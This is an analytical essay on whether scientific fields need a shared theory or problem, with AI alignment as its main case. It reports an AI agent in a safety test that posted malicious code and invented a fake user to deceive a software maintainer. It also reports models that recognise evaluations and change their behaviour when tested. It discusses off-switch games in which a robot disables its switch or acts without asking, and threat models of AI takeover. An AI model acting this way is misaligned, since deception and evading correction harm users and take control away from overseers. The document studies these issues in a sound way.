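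In the *Supplemental Materials* to a guide for researchers, Hurt, Harley and Clark (2020) called it "somewhat premature" to say that the field had unified around 2000. Many of the research programmes they examined were still fairly isolated and only beginning to collaborate. They also found that searches for words like "sustainable", which most earlier studies had relied on, would miss about a third of the relevant work. Leaving out researchers who don't use the field's vocabulary may make it look more united than it is. No journal had published even 5% of the 20,813 works they counted.

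An obvious explanation for the field's growth, besides its members' interest in a common problem, is that governments and companies adopted the goal of sustainable development and universities responded. *How to run a sustainability science research group sustainably?* lists journals, professorships, departments and research programmes as signs that the field has come of age. Some researchers probably took up the subject and its vocabulary because there was funding for it. Nobody has solved the problem, so we can't yet tell whether the field's members would stay together afterwards. Luís Bettencourt said only that a legitimate scientific practice was now in place, and that nobody knew whether it would solve the problems it was meant for.

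### Operational research

Operational research began in Britain just before the Second World War, when scientists started to study how the armed forces used their equipment. According to *The futures of OR* (Pidd, 2001), distinguished physical scientists refused to only design better gadgets and worked on tactics as well. The physicist Patrick Blackett's wartime team at Anti-Aircraft Command included physiologists, a surveyor and an astrophysicist.

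Blackett's later group at the Admiralty found that submarines sank about the same number of ships from a convoy whatever its size. If they sank six, a convoy of 30 lost a fifth of its ships and a convoy of 60 only a tenth, so the navy could save ships by sailing fewer, larger convoys. The scientists reached this conclusion from records of losses and a goal that nobody disputed, without needing a common theory.

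After the war, practitioners moved into industry and government. Universities began to teach the subject, largely as a set of mathematical techniques, such as methods for finding the cheapest schedule or the best mix of products. In the simplest form, which Pidd calls decision mathematics, the analyst lists the options, estimates the outcomes of each and calculates which is best. Herbert Simon, whose work with Newell had helped found cognitive science, objected that this assumes free and perfect information and preferences that never change.

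Russell Ackoff, an American pioneer of the subject, attacked this development in two papers at the British society's 1978 conference. Ackoff (1979), in *The Future of Operational Research is Past*, blamed academics for three effects on practice: organisations had dispersed their operational researchers, other people had displaced them, and the field had lost its mixture of disciplines. He wrote that problems had shaped the field for its first two decades, but now "the nature of the situations it faces is dictated by the techniques" (quoted on the management blog McGee's Musings, 2003). Others shared his concern, and *Changing the Future of Operations Research*, also from 1979, warned that the field might lose its identity and disappear into other fields.

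Ackoff's follow-up paper proposed what he called an alternative paradigm, and others took it seriously. *Paradigms and problem-solving in operations research* (Niiniluoto, 1984) examined it as a question in the philosophy of science. *The Practice of OR* (Sims, 1981) described trying to follow Ackoff's suggestions in practical work and the obstacles to doing so.

Two decades later, Pidd pointed out that the field had survived and, in Britain, had changed in some of the ways Ackoff wanted. Some practitioners now used "soft" methods, which help people in an organisation work out what their problem is before anyone calculates a solution. Employers wanted the field's skills more than ever, but they hired graduates as business modellers or credit analysts and seldom as operational researchers. The British society had about 3,000 members and its American counterpart about 10,000, and neither had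 grown much in twenty years. Ackoff was therefore wrong about the field's death, at least outside American universities, but largely right about its dispersal. He was also hardly neutral. He later said of the field, "I did not abandon it; it abandoned me", according to an obituary from INFORMS (2009), the American society.

Operational research seems to have become less unified because its members redefined their problem, much as AI researchers did in cognitive science. Academics who had once asked what an organisation should do came to ask how to solve a class of equations, which a mathematician can answer without a physiologist's help. They still shared a method, but it belonged mainly to one discipline. Other causes also contributed. The end of the war removed the most urgent common goal. University departments could examine students on techniques far more easily than on judgement. Many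 of the techniques also worked very well, especially once computers were available, so it was reasonable to specialise in them.

### The limits of the comparison

These four fields were chosen with their outcomes already known, so they cannot show how often theories or problems hold fields together. They don't include the many attempts that failed too early for anyone to write their history. The fields also differ in age. Sustainability science has existed under that name for about 25 years, and operational research still looked healthy to most people at that age.

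The labels are also debatable. Evolutionary biologists had a problem as well as a theory, and if their field is classified by its problem, no case remains in which a theory alone produced a lasting field. Operational research could equally count as a field with a shared method.

The cases are more useful for refuting sweeping claims than for explaining why a field lasted or dispersed. Cybernetics had a successful theory and still dispersed, so a theory is not always enough to hold a field together. Sustainability science attracted tens of thousands of authors without a theory that most of them accept, so a field can grow large before it has a shared theory. Money and institutions could have changed the outcome in all four cases, and nobody can test how the fields would have developed with different funding.

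### Asking the members

In *Shared Cognitive–Emotional–Interactional Platforms*, Boix Mansilla, Lamont and Sato (2015) studied nine interdisciplinary networks, each with eight to fifteen members from at least three disciplines, on subjects from ageing to the chemical origins of life. They gave out questionnaires, observed five networks' meetings and interviewed 57 members about what success meant and what had brought it about.

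Members gave intellectual and social reasons about equally often. The most common reason, mentioned by 65%, was the intellectual quality of the people involved, such as their expertise and open-mindedness. A clear collective mission and good feelings about colleagues and oneself, such as trust and respect, were each mentioned by 58%, productive framing of the problem by 54%, and a friendly atmosphere by 53%. Fewer, 42%, mentioned shared intellectual tools, such as a common language or method, which is the category closest to a shared theory.

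The networks behind these averages differed widely. In one network, all six people interviewed mentioned both a clear mission and the framing of the problem. In another, only one of eleven mentioned a mission and three mentioned the framing. People can evidently describe a collaboration as successful without thinking much about a common problem.

The sample favours success, because Boix Mansilla and colleagues chose the networks in consultation with funders who considered them successful. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether failed networks lack qualities such as a mission and pleasant dinners. The members also knew what their funders wanted, which may have influenced their answers. One funder expected results with practical value for society, and the members it funded spoke of wanting to change the world for the better. Of all those interviewed, 56% counted the funder's effective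 investment among the conditions for success.

The interviews also suggest that a group can form before it has a shared problem. One funder encouraged "big questions" and supported people for years without demanding particular results, which gave them time to settle gradually on a loosely worded problem to study together. A network on "successful societies" found that phrase unmanageably broad and added the subtitle "how institutions and cultural repertoires affect health and capabilities". A sociologist could join through "cultural repertoires" and a health researcher through "health", without either having to accept a single question that covered everyone's work.

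## Do alignment researchers share one problem?

The researchers who studied "successful societies" found that a loosely worded problem can bring together people who would never agree on a precise one. AI alignment may be another such problem. Nearly everyone who uses the term wants AI systems to behave well, but they differ on which systems they mean and what counts as behaving well.

### Four statements of the problem

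Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, point out that alignment is a relation between two things, so a definition has to say what we are aligning and with what. Published definitions differ on both.

The most modest aim is to make a system do what its operator intends, which Jha and colleagues call "task reliability". In 2022 OpenAI's researchers wrote that language models were not aligned with their users, because they could produce text that was untruthful, toxic or unhelpful. On this view, someone who gets a chatbot to make fewer false statements, or a vision model to describe pictures accurately, is doing alignment research.

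A more ambitious aim is to give a system good values. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) repeats the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of what a system might be aligned with: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values. These can conflict even in one person. Someone trying to quit smoking might tell an assistant to order cigarettes and really want them tonight, even though getting them is against their interest. A system with good values would also have to consider everyone else.

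Other researchers want to prevent a catastrophe caused by systems more capable than people. They fear that such a system will pursue an objective its makers did not intend and hide this until nobody can stop it. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) describes the task as controlling an advanced AI's motivations well enough to prevent "rogue behavior", even when the system could get away with it. Jha and colleagues call this ideal "takeover avoidance" and find that the phrase "AI alignment" first appeared in research of this kind, around 2016.

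The broadest aim is to reduce any harm from AI, including bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. People with this aim more often call their subject AI safety or AI ethics, but some also call it alignment. They think alignment applies to a system together with the setting in which people use it. A program that recommends videos may get more clicks, exactly as its designers wanted, and still count as misaligned because it divides its audience.

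### A harmful request

Suppose a user asks an assistant for phone scripts that will persuade elderly people to read out their bank passwords. The assistant understands the request, writes excellent scripts, and honestly tells the user which one is likely to work best.

| Aim | Is the assistant misaligned? |
|---|---|
| Do what the operator intends | No, if the operator is the user. Yes, if it is a company that forbids fraud |
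| Have good values | Yes, because it helps to rob people |
| Avoid a takeover | No, because it has no aims of its own and obeys a human being |
| Reduce any harm | Yes, whoever intended the harm |

The third answer depends on what counts as a catastrophe. If the user had asked for a virus that could start a pandemic, the assistant would still be obedient. Somebody worried only about takeover could still call this misuse rather than misalignment, but somebody worried about catastrophes in general could not dismiss it so easily. Jha and colleagues define takeover avoidance loosely. Under their definition, a system is misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world", which might cover the telephone scripts too, although the danger they describe is a system with hidden objectives.

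*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) would classify the case by intent. It reserves "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for defence against deliberate attacks. If the user had tricked the assistant into ignoring its safeguards, this would be a security failure.

Großmann thinks that a harmful result can never by itself show that a system was misaligned. He compares alignment with negligence law, where courts judge people by what they could have known when they acted. If an AI system had invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000, it might have done just what its makers wanted. Harm from language models decades later could not make that system misaligned in retrospect. This is a good argument against calling everything that goes wrong "misaligned". But it doesn't settle the case of the scripts, where the harm was foreseeable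 and people still have to decide whose intentions the assistant should have followed.

Training the assistant to refuse would improve it by the second and fourth standards and make it less obedient to the user. Jha and colleagues describe a sharper conflict. A model that makes fewer false statements is more reliable and spreads less misinformation, but researchers who fear an AI takeover may object to the training that achieves this, because it also makes the model more competent, perhaps at deceiving its supervisors.

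Some failures count as failures under every definition of alignment. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and helped to invent the method of training models on people's ratings, described one at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Shivaune Field, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested an agent running on Claude, Anthropic's model, by giving it a challenge. To complete it, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent invented another user to persuade the maintainer that the code was reasonable. The agent did this without being asked, acted dishonestly, worked against a person who was trying to stop it, and could have hurt people who used the software. The definitions lead to different judgements mainly when a system does what somebody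 wants and that person wants something bad.

### The Safety Conception

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) makes the fullest case for uniting researchers around the broadest aim. Under its "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This covers work on bias, surveillance and job loss as well as AI takeover. It excludes research on how AI could help people flourish and much of the work on who may legitimately exercise power through AI, because these are not about harm.

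They claim that researchers say they accept this conception but do not apply it. Wikipedia's article on AI safety defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that it is "particularly concerned with existential risks", which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. The AI Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss technical work, says it exists mainly because powerful misaligned AI may be the greatest risk our civilisation has faced. A 2024 study of the AI safety community by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues found that its members were generally interested in preventing long-term catastrophes. People often treat research on bias or misinformation as marginal to AI safety or outside it.

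Much of this evidence comes from other definitions and mission statements, so it too shows what people profess. A field can also be especially concerned with one harm without excluding others. Decisions would be better evidence, such as which papers reviewers rejected as off topic and which applicants funders turned down. Still, the pattern is consistent enough to suggest that many researchers have a narrower field in mind than the one they define.

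Harding and Kirk-Giannini give two reasons for adopting the broad definition in practice. First, it explains why philosophers who ask whether any intelligent agent would have reason to seek power belong in the same field as engineers who build software that spots unusual inputs. Defining the field by future catastrophes would leave out much of the engineering, which concerns present systems and ordinary faults, while defining it by engineering methods, as other writers have proposed, would leave out the philosophy. Second, the broad definition brings out connections between harms. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because it learned from text containing both.

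They also favor the broad definition because they think it would do more to reduce harm. They compare a community that chooses projects by how much harm each should prevent with one that considers only future catastrophes. The second community will automatically pass over some projects that would have done more good. It may also treat two similar experiments on today's models differently because only one team mentioned future systems. Companies could also talk about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation.

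They anticipate the worry that catastrophic risks would get less attention. They reply that if work on those risks prevents more harm than other work, which they doubt, a community that judges projects on their merits will still put it first.

The comparison between the two communities is less fair than it looks, because any community that always chose the projects that reduced harm most would reduce harm most, whatever it called itself. The better definition is the one that would lead real reviewers and funders to choose better projects. They would have to compare a measured reduction in unfair loan decisions with a disputed reduction in the chance of human extinction, and the word "harm" provides no scale for comparing them.

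### The case for a narrower field

Lin and colleagues defend narrow boundaries because different dangers need different tools. If Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line, she can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation, and if he gets a different number, he knows noise has changed something. A checksum is useless against an enemy who alters the message on purpose, because the enemy can calculate a new one to match. To detect that, Alice and Bob need cryptography and a secret key.

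They use the example to separate safety from security, but it also supports treating takeover separately from other harms. A hiring program that discriminates against women does not try to look fair when it is audited, but a system with aims of its own might. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano said in a lecture that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested, and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. If so, a test that reliably finds bias may be of little use on a system that is trying to pass it. It seems to me that we shouldn't rely on general expertise in harm to evaluate such systems.

 

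Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones (evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). Anyone who agrees with him will expect little from a field that works mostly on the faults of present systems.

Jha and colleagues suggest separate pools of reviewers, and even separate conferences, for the different ideals. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) doubts that the safety and ethics communities could merge, because their priorities and funding sources differ. It adds that a forced synthesis might dilute independent lines of research, but it calls for the two communities to work together on particular problems.

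These arguments support specialisation more than they support a narrow definition. Cancer researchers and heart surgeons both belong to medicine, and AI safety could be a similarly broad name. But cancer researchers don't read papers on heart surgery just because both subjects concern health. If "harm from AI" is as broad as "health", it will do little to hold researchers together.

### Who works with whom?

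Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how much AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers collaborate. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 that were mainly about one subject or the other. They then linked coauthors, leaving out anyone with only one paper. By their count, 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field.

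The 83.1% figure probably leaves out many of the people who work on both safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller describe it as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but 51% of the researchers in the network had worked on both. People who work on only one could hardly account for so many of all the links unless those who work on both had unusually few co-authors.

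Roytburg and Miller's abstract also reports that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the camps, but their detailed results concern authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the camps. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having many co-authors, and it would exist without any divide.

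Safety and ethics researchers are somewhat separated. A chain of at most five links connects 16.9% of the pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were random. The figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety authors but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors, so ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

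All these results depend on how the study sorted papers. Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics, and classified each paper by the share of its matches that came from each list. "AI transparency" is on the safety list and "transparency" on the ethics list. In a trial on 225 papers, the keywords had a false-positive rate of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics, so they often picked out papers on other subjects. A language model, whose decisions agreed closely with those of two human readers, then removed the irrelevant papers, but the keywords still determined which camp each remaining paper was assigned to.

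The safety list also includes both "human feedback" and "existential risk", so a paper on making a chatbot more helpful and a paper on preventing an AI takeover can both count as safety. The study therefore can't show whether people with those two aims work together, and that question matters more for alignment than the distance between safety and ethics.

The AI safety and AI ethics camps began separately. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), both took shape from the mid-2010s. Safety researchers focused at first on alignment, while ethics researchers focused on principles such as fairness, privacy and accountability, and paid particular attention to the people AI systems affect. Their separation is therefore weak evidence for the prediction that a field with a shared problem splits when its members redefine that problem.

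### Is there a danger at all?

AI experts also disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 of them, mostly academics, and found two clusters of opinion. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own and that we can always turn them off. The other saw advanced AI as an agent that may escape control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

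| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |

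The first and third rows add up to 120%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of the experts thought both that people exaggerate the danger and that researchers should worry about it anyway. These experts can share the problem with those who are much more alarmed, because they agree about what would be bad and differ only about how likely it is. But the usual description of a takeover assumes that an AI system will pursue goals. People who expect AI to remain a tool reject that assumption, so for them there may be no such problem to solve.

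A third of the experts had at most heard of the alignment problem, and 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would help systems achieve very different goals. The experts who were least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field concludes that better explanations of the basic concepts would help. They might, but people who see no danger have little reason to read them.

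Only about a tenth of the 1,090 people invited to take the survey did so, and about ten of those respondents were safety researchers, most of whom came through a single fellowship. The survey is therefore better evidence about machine learning researchers than about the alignment field. It also predates the rapid progress of 2026, so the 42% who thought AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to worry about may since have changed their minds.

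### Whose values?

The aim of giving AI good values has drawn the most complaints about vagueness. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that the phrase "value alignment" has no agreed meaning. They read 94 papers and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. 82% used people's preferences as a proxy for their values, typically by having someone pick the better of two answers from a model. 91% did not specify which group's values they meant.

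Some of this is unsurprising given the sample. Smart and colleagues chose papers that cited at least one of four well-known works, all of which train models on human preferences or feedback. Their readers also disagreed fairly often. Two readers agreed on whether a paper defined values 75% of the time, which is only modestly better than chance because one answer was much more common than the other. But *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 172 papers, came to a similar conclusion. It found that researchers generally shared a high-level understanding of value alignment, while their definitions were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) proposes treating value alignment as a class of problems instead of a single challenge.

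Researchers sometimes leave a definition out on purpose. Smart and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Collin Burns and others that says there is "no need to solve human values" before aligning a model that could do research better than people. Burns and his colleagues wanted to make such a model safe enough to avoid a catastrophe, and thought philosophers could argue about values afterwards. This is a sensible division of labour for anyone who mainly wants to prevent a takeover, but it postpones the central question for anyone who wants the model itself to have good values.

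### The problem as people put it in 2026

Christiano began at the Hinton Lectures with the outcome he wants to avoid, an AI takeover. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him defining it as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots". Anyone who wanted to stop them, including the American president, would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought the chance of a takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

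Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, said the obstacle is that being intelligent and wanting what we want are "two very different things", and that a system can produce answers people like without pursuing the goals they intended. A few days later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Christiano. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises the plan for alignment as building a superintelligence that does what we ask "the way we mean it".

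Together, these remarks supply all three parts of Dörner's definition of a problem, with a takeover as the undesired state and a system that does what people mean as the desired one. Two of the rival statements of alignment describe parts of one problem here, since following the operator's intentions is a way to avoid a takeover.

The word "we" hides a disagreement, though. A superintelligence that did exactly what its operator meant would not take over, but it would give that operator enormous power, and the operator might be the person who wanted the telephone scripts. Researchers who want AI to have good values would not regard this as a solution. Großmann doubts that any property of a single system could be a solution. He argues that even well-behaved systems can do serious harm together through competition and their effects on institutions, so safety will need continual work. People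 who agree about the danger can also disagree about what to do now. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he admits few people share this view.

Researchers who take the danger of takeover seriously therefore share a problem, at least in that they agree on what they are trying to prevent. Those who make today's assistants more reliable share part of it, because both groups count it as a failure when a system ignores what its operator meant. Most researchers on bias, privacy and other social harms work on something else, and many would say so themselves. The usual description of alignment as a field with one shared problem fits the people who first used the phrase around 2016 much better than everyone who uses it now.

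## What does alignment do without a shared theory?

Alignment researchers are usually described as having no shared theory. This is truer now than it was around 2016, when many of the people who worried about an AI takeover pictured an advanced AI system as an agent that maximises expected utility, an idea they borrowed from economics and decision theory. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, and this kind of agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility.

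### The off switch

If advanced AI systems are like that, a system with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for a design that would remove this reason. In the game, a robot tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what the person wants. It can act at once, disabling its off switch if necessary, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to decide whether to allow it.

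Suppose the robot thinks an action is equally likely to be worth +4 or −6 to the person, who knows which it is:

| The robot's choice | If the action is worth +4 | If the action is worth −6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 4 | −6 | −1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Waiting is best because the person will stop the robot only if the action is bad, and in that case a robot that works for the person does better by stopping. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

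The proof holds only if the person chooses well. If the person makes the wrong choice a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 2 − 5e on average, so the robot should switch itself off when the error rate is above 40%. With payoffs of +6 and −4, acting at once is worth 1 and waiting is worth 3 − 5e, so an error rate above 40% instead gives the robot a reason to disable the switch. That is sometimes desirable, since a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

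*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a robot can do better by acting without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational, if each sees only part of the situation. Suppose a robot could delete some files. Only the person knows whether the files matter, and only the robot knows whether there is a backup. Deleting junk is worth +5. Deleting important files is worth +2 if there is a backup, because it frees space, and −5 if there isn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and the robot cannot tell the person about the backup. If the files matter, the person will rationally refuse, since the average of +2 and −5 is negative. A robot that sees a backup therefore gets 2.5 on average by asking and 3.5 by deleting without asking.

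In this kind of research, new results build easily on earlier ones. The later paper kept the same players and options, changed what the players can see, and showed a case where the earlier theorem fails. For the people who worked on such games, the off-switch problem was a small exemplar in Kuhn's sense, a solved case they could use as a model for further work.

### What language models changed

Language models did not fit the picture of a single-minded maximiser well. Developers first train them to predict how a text continues and then adjust them, often using people's ratings of their answers. Nobody writes down a utility function for the finished model, and it isn't obvious that it has one. *AI Safety is Challenging*, a chapter of an online textbook for newcomers, mentions recent criticism of arguments based on utility maximisation. It adds that Alex Turner, main author of a well-known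 theorem about why very different goals lead to similar dangerous behaviour, now considers the theorem a poor way to think about the problem. People who expected a single-minded maximiser would not have predicted Evan Hubinger's view that it would be "a pretty close call" whether to trust the considered wishes of Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, or those of an average human being.

But alignment researchers may still rely on the old theory without noticing. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a "preferentist" approach that combines four ideas: people act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, which a utility function can represent; rational agents maximise expected utility; an AI system that serves one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences; and a system that serves many people should do the same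 for their combined preferences. They call this a cluster of views and not a unified theory, but they argue that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of the four.

Their best example is the most common method of training chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare two answers, A and B, and a program turns their choices into scores. It usually assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A is

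1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is how much more A is worth than B. (Rumelhart and McClelland used the same S-shaped formula for the chance that a unit comes on.) If raters choose A 73% of the time, the program concludes that A is worth 1 more than B. If they choose it 88% of the time, the difference is 2. Training then pushes the model towards answers with high scores.

The formula gives the same result whether a hundred people all lean slightly towards A or 73 firmly want A and 27 firmly want B. It also assumes that people choose reasonably well. Someone who picks tea over coffee probably prefers tea, but they might prefer coffee and be very bad at choosing what they prefer, and their choices alone can't rule this out. Some people may also have no common scale on which to weigh honesty against kindness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer to align a system with standards that suit its role,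 negotiated by the people affected. For instance, a good assistant would refuse to write phone scripts for a fraudster, however strongly the fraudster preferred it.

Smart and colleagues found utility maximisation in 87% of the 94 papers on value alignment they sampled. That figure may reflect the sample more than a shared theory, because the sample centres on training with preferences or feedback, which involves maximising a score. An engineer can use the formula without believing that people have utility functions, just as a psychologist can use Bayes' rule without believing that people calculate with it. Smart and colleagues also mention a 2025 finding that more capable language models make choices increasingly consistent with utility theory, but they question whether this is surprising, given how developers train the models. If training does explain the trend, utility theory is becoming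 a better description of AI systems partly because developers use it to build them.

Expected utility now looks more like a shared method than a shared theory, although it still influences the questions people ask. Researchers who doubt that values reduce to preferences can ask how to make a system do what people intend, but the question of how best to add up everybody's utility makes little sense to them.

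### Is the field pre-paradigmatic?

Those who call alignment pre-paradigmatic don't all mean the same thing. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short glossary entry from researchers who study the foundations of agency, says the field agrees on a cluster of problems but not on concepts, theories or methods. The textbook *AI Safety is Challenging* uses the same word but reports disagreement about the core problems too, such as whether to expect a takeover or a gradual loss of control. Shared problems hold the field together in the glossary entry's account, but if researchers also disagree about those, they would have less in common beyond a general worry.

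Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, accepts the label but warns against trying to lose it too soon. He compares alignment with complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. Complexity theorists can judge a paper without knowing who wrote it, because they all know what kinds of result there are and how each one fits in. Readers of alignment research often have to guess a paper's "school" from the author's name. But Shimi sees two dangers in choosing a single paradigm. If everyone first tried to understand a deep concept such as agency, the work could take decades that the field may not have. Researchers could also make rapid progress on the wrong problem if they all adopted one definition of "AI" and one of "well-behaved". He would let several paradigms coexist, as long as researchers state what they mean by both terms.

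Some of Shimi's readers doubted that anyone wanted to impose a paradigm, and he admitted that he had heard the idea only in private conversations. His worry about premature definitions still seems sound, because a field that had committed to utility maximisers in 2016 would have had to rethink a great deal when language models arrived.

Another alignment researcher has argued that the label "pre-paradigmatic" describes one community rather than the subject. This researcher encounters the term almost only on a few online forums and in courses connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has funded much of the work on catastrophic risks from AI. Readers on those forums, the researcher argues, reward first steps in a new paradigm more than results within an old one. Several funders have said they want to support pre-paradigmatic research, which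 gives the people they fund a reason to stay at that stage. Meanwhile, machine learning researchers who study bias in datasets or the insides of neural networks already have a good paradigm, which the rest of their discipline supports.

The claim about what readers reward is an impression, with no counts to support it. But the 94 papers that Smart and colleagues read look rather like what Kuhn called normal science, which is solving puzzles within a paradigm. Most use similar mathematics, and many use the same dataset or the same three goals of making a model helpful, harmless and honest. So part of alignment has a paradigm, at least in Kuhn's wide sense. The people who call the field pre-paradigmatic mostly doubt that this paradigm will work on systems more capable than humans.

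That doubt is hard to settle in the way Kuhn described, because the most important problem the schools share concerns systems that do not exist yet. Researchers also disagree about how much they can learn about future systems from present ones. Optimists expect methods that work now to keep working, while pessimists think success with a weaker system is weak evidence about a stronger one. Both sides have more to study after recent failures, such as that of the agent that invented a second user to win an argument with a software maintainer, but they still cannot test a method on a system that could take over.

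### Theories with a limited job

Alignment researchers have no general theory, but they have developed several theories that each cover part of the problem. The off-switch game is one of the assistance games, in which a machine tries to help a person whose wishes it has to learn. These games explain why uncertainty about what people want can make a machine safer, but not how to make a trained network uncertain in this way or how to check that it is.

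In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to judge answers that people cannot check by themselves. Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Suppose they give different totals for a list of about a million numbers, far too many for the judge to add up. The judge asks each system for the subtotal of each half. Since the totals differ, at least one pair of subtotals must differ. The judge picks a half where they differ, splits it in the same way and asks again. After about twenty rounds the systems disagree about a single number, and the judge looks it up. The judge therefore catches a system that lies about the total, provided its opponent is honest and competent. This reasoning helps much less with questions that don't break into parts a judge can check, such as whether a plan is wise.

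One recent attempt at a more general theory comes from learning theory, the mathematics of when a system that does well on examples will also do well on new cases. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) argues that alignment lacks a general theory with useful guarantees. In its example, a driverless car that learns by imitating human drivers can improve its score by predicting ordinary driving more accurately, even while it gets worse at avoiding rare hazards. The paper proposes replacing the single score with a large collection of requirements, each specifying what to measure, in which situations, and how much failure is acceptable. Once the car imitates people well enough, imitating them better doesn't count further and cannot make up for hitting a pedestrian.

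The developers train the system on some requirements and test it on new ones. Alignment then becomes a question about generalisation, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate how much testing is needed to answer it. They score a system by the average square of the amount by which it misses its requirements, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. A developer may want to know how much worse the system does on requirements in general than on those used in training. Estimating this to within 0.1 at 95% confidence takes 3,506 new requirements and 70,120 new examples with the simplest of their methods. Estimating it to within 0.01 takes about 350,000 requirements and 70 million examples. A more sophisticated method needs fewer examples.

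These guarantees cover only the kinds of requirement that someone thought to include. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to choose requirements that capture what people want, or when a system will generalise to new requirements. The calculation also assumes that a system behaves the same way in use as in the tests, which would be false for a system that could recognise a test. The framework does not specify what an advanced AI system is like inside or what it will pursue. This may help the framework spread, because people who expect AI to remain a tool and people who expect it to scheme could both use it. For the same reason, the framework is closer to a shared method than to the kind of theory that expected utility once provided.

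*Out of Control* (2025) proposes a common framework for alignment based on control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics that deals with feedback. It argues that alignment results are hard to compare because so little of the work is formal, and that different methods are hard to combine. It proposes describing every method by the layer of an AI system on which it acts, then analysing the layers together. The paper recommends using this framework alongside existing approaches. But the framework relies on optimal control theory, which works out how to steer a system at the lowest cost, so somebody has to define what counts as a cost, which brings back much of the original problem.

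### Outside and inside

Researchers also disagree about where to look for misalignment. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (Reis and La Cava, 2025) describes the field as "deeply divided" between behavioural and representational approaches. Behavioural researchers study a model's inputs and outputs, and correct the model by rewarding better outputs. Representational researchers examine the activity inside the network. They might check, for example, that a model's internal patterns for "bicycle" and "unicycle" are more alike than its patterns for "bicycle" and "giraffe". They can also try to change a model's behaviour by adjusting these patterns while it runs.

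Testing a model's behaviour and examining its internals might each make up for the other's weaknesses. Behavioural tests measure what people care about, and anyone can run them even if a company keeps the model's inner workings secret. But a model can pass every test that people thought of and fail on the next input, or behave well only when it is being watched. Looking inside might expose such a model. However, the number of internal patterns to examine becomes enormous as models grow, and the methods mostly find concepts that researchers already know to look for. A pattern may also have little effect on what the model does.

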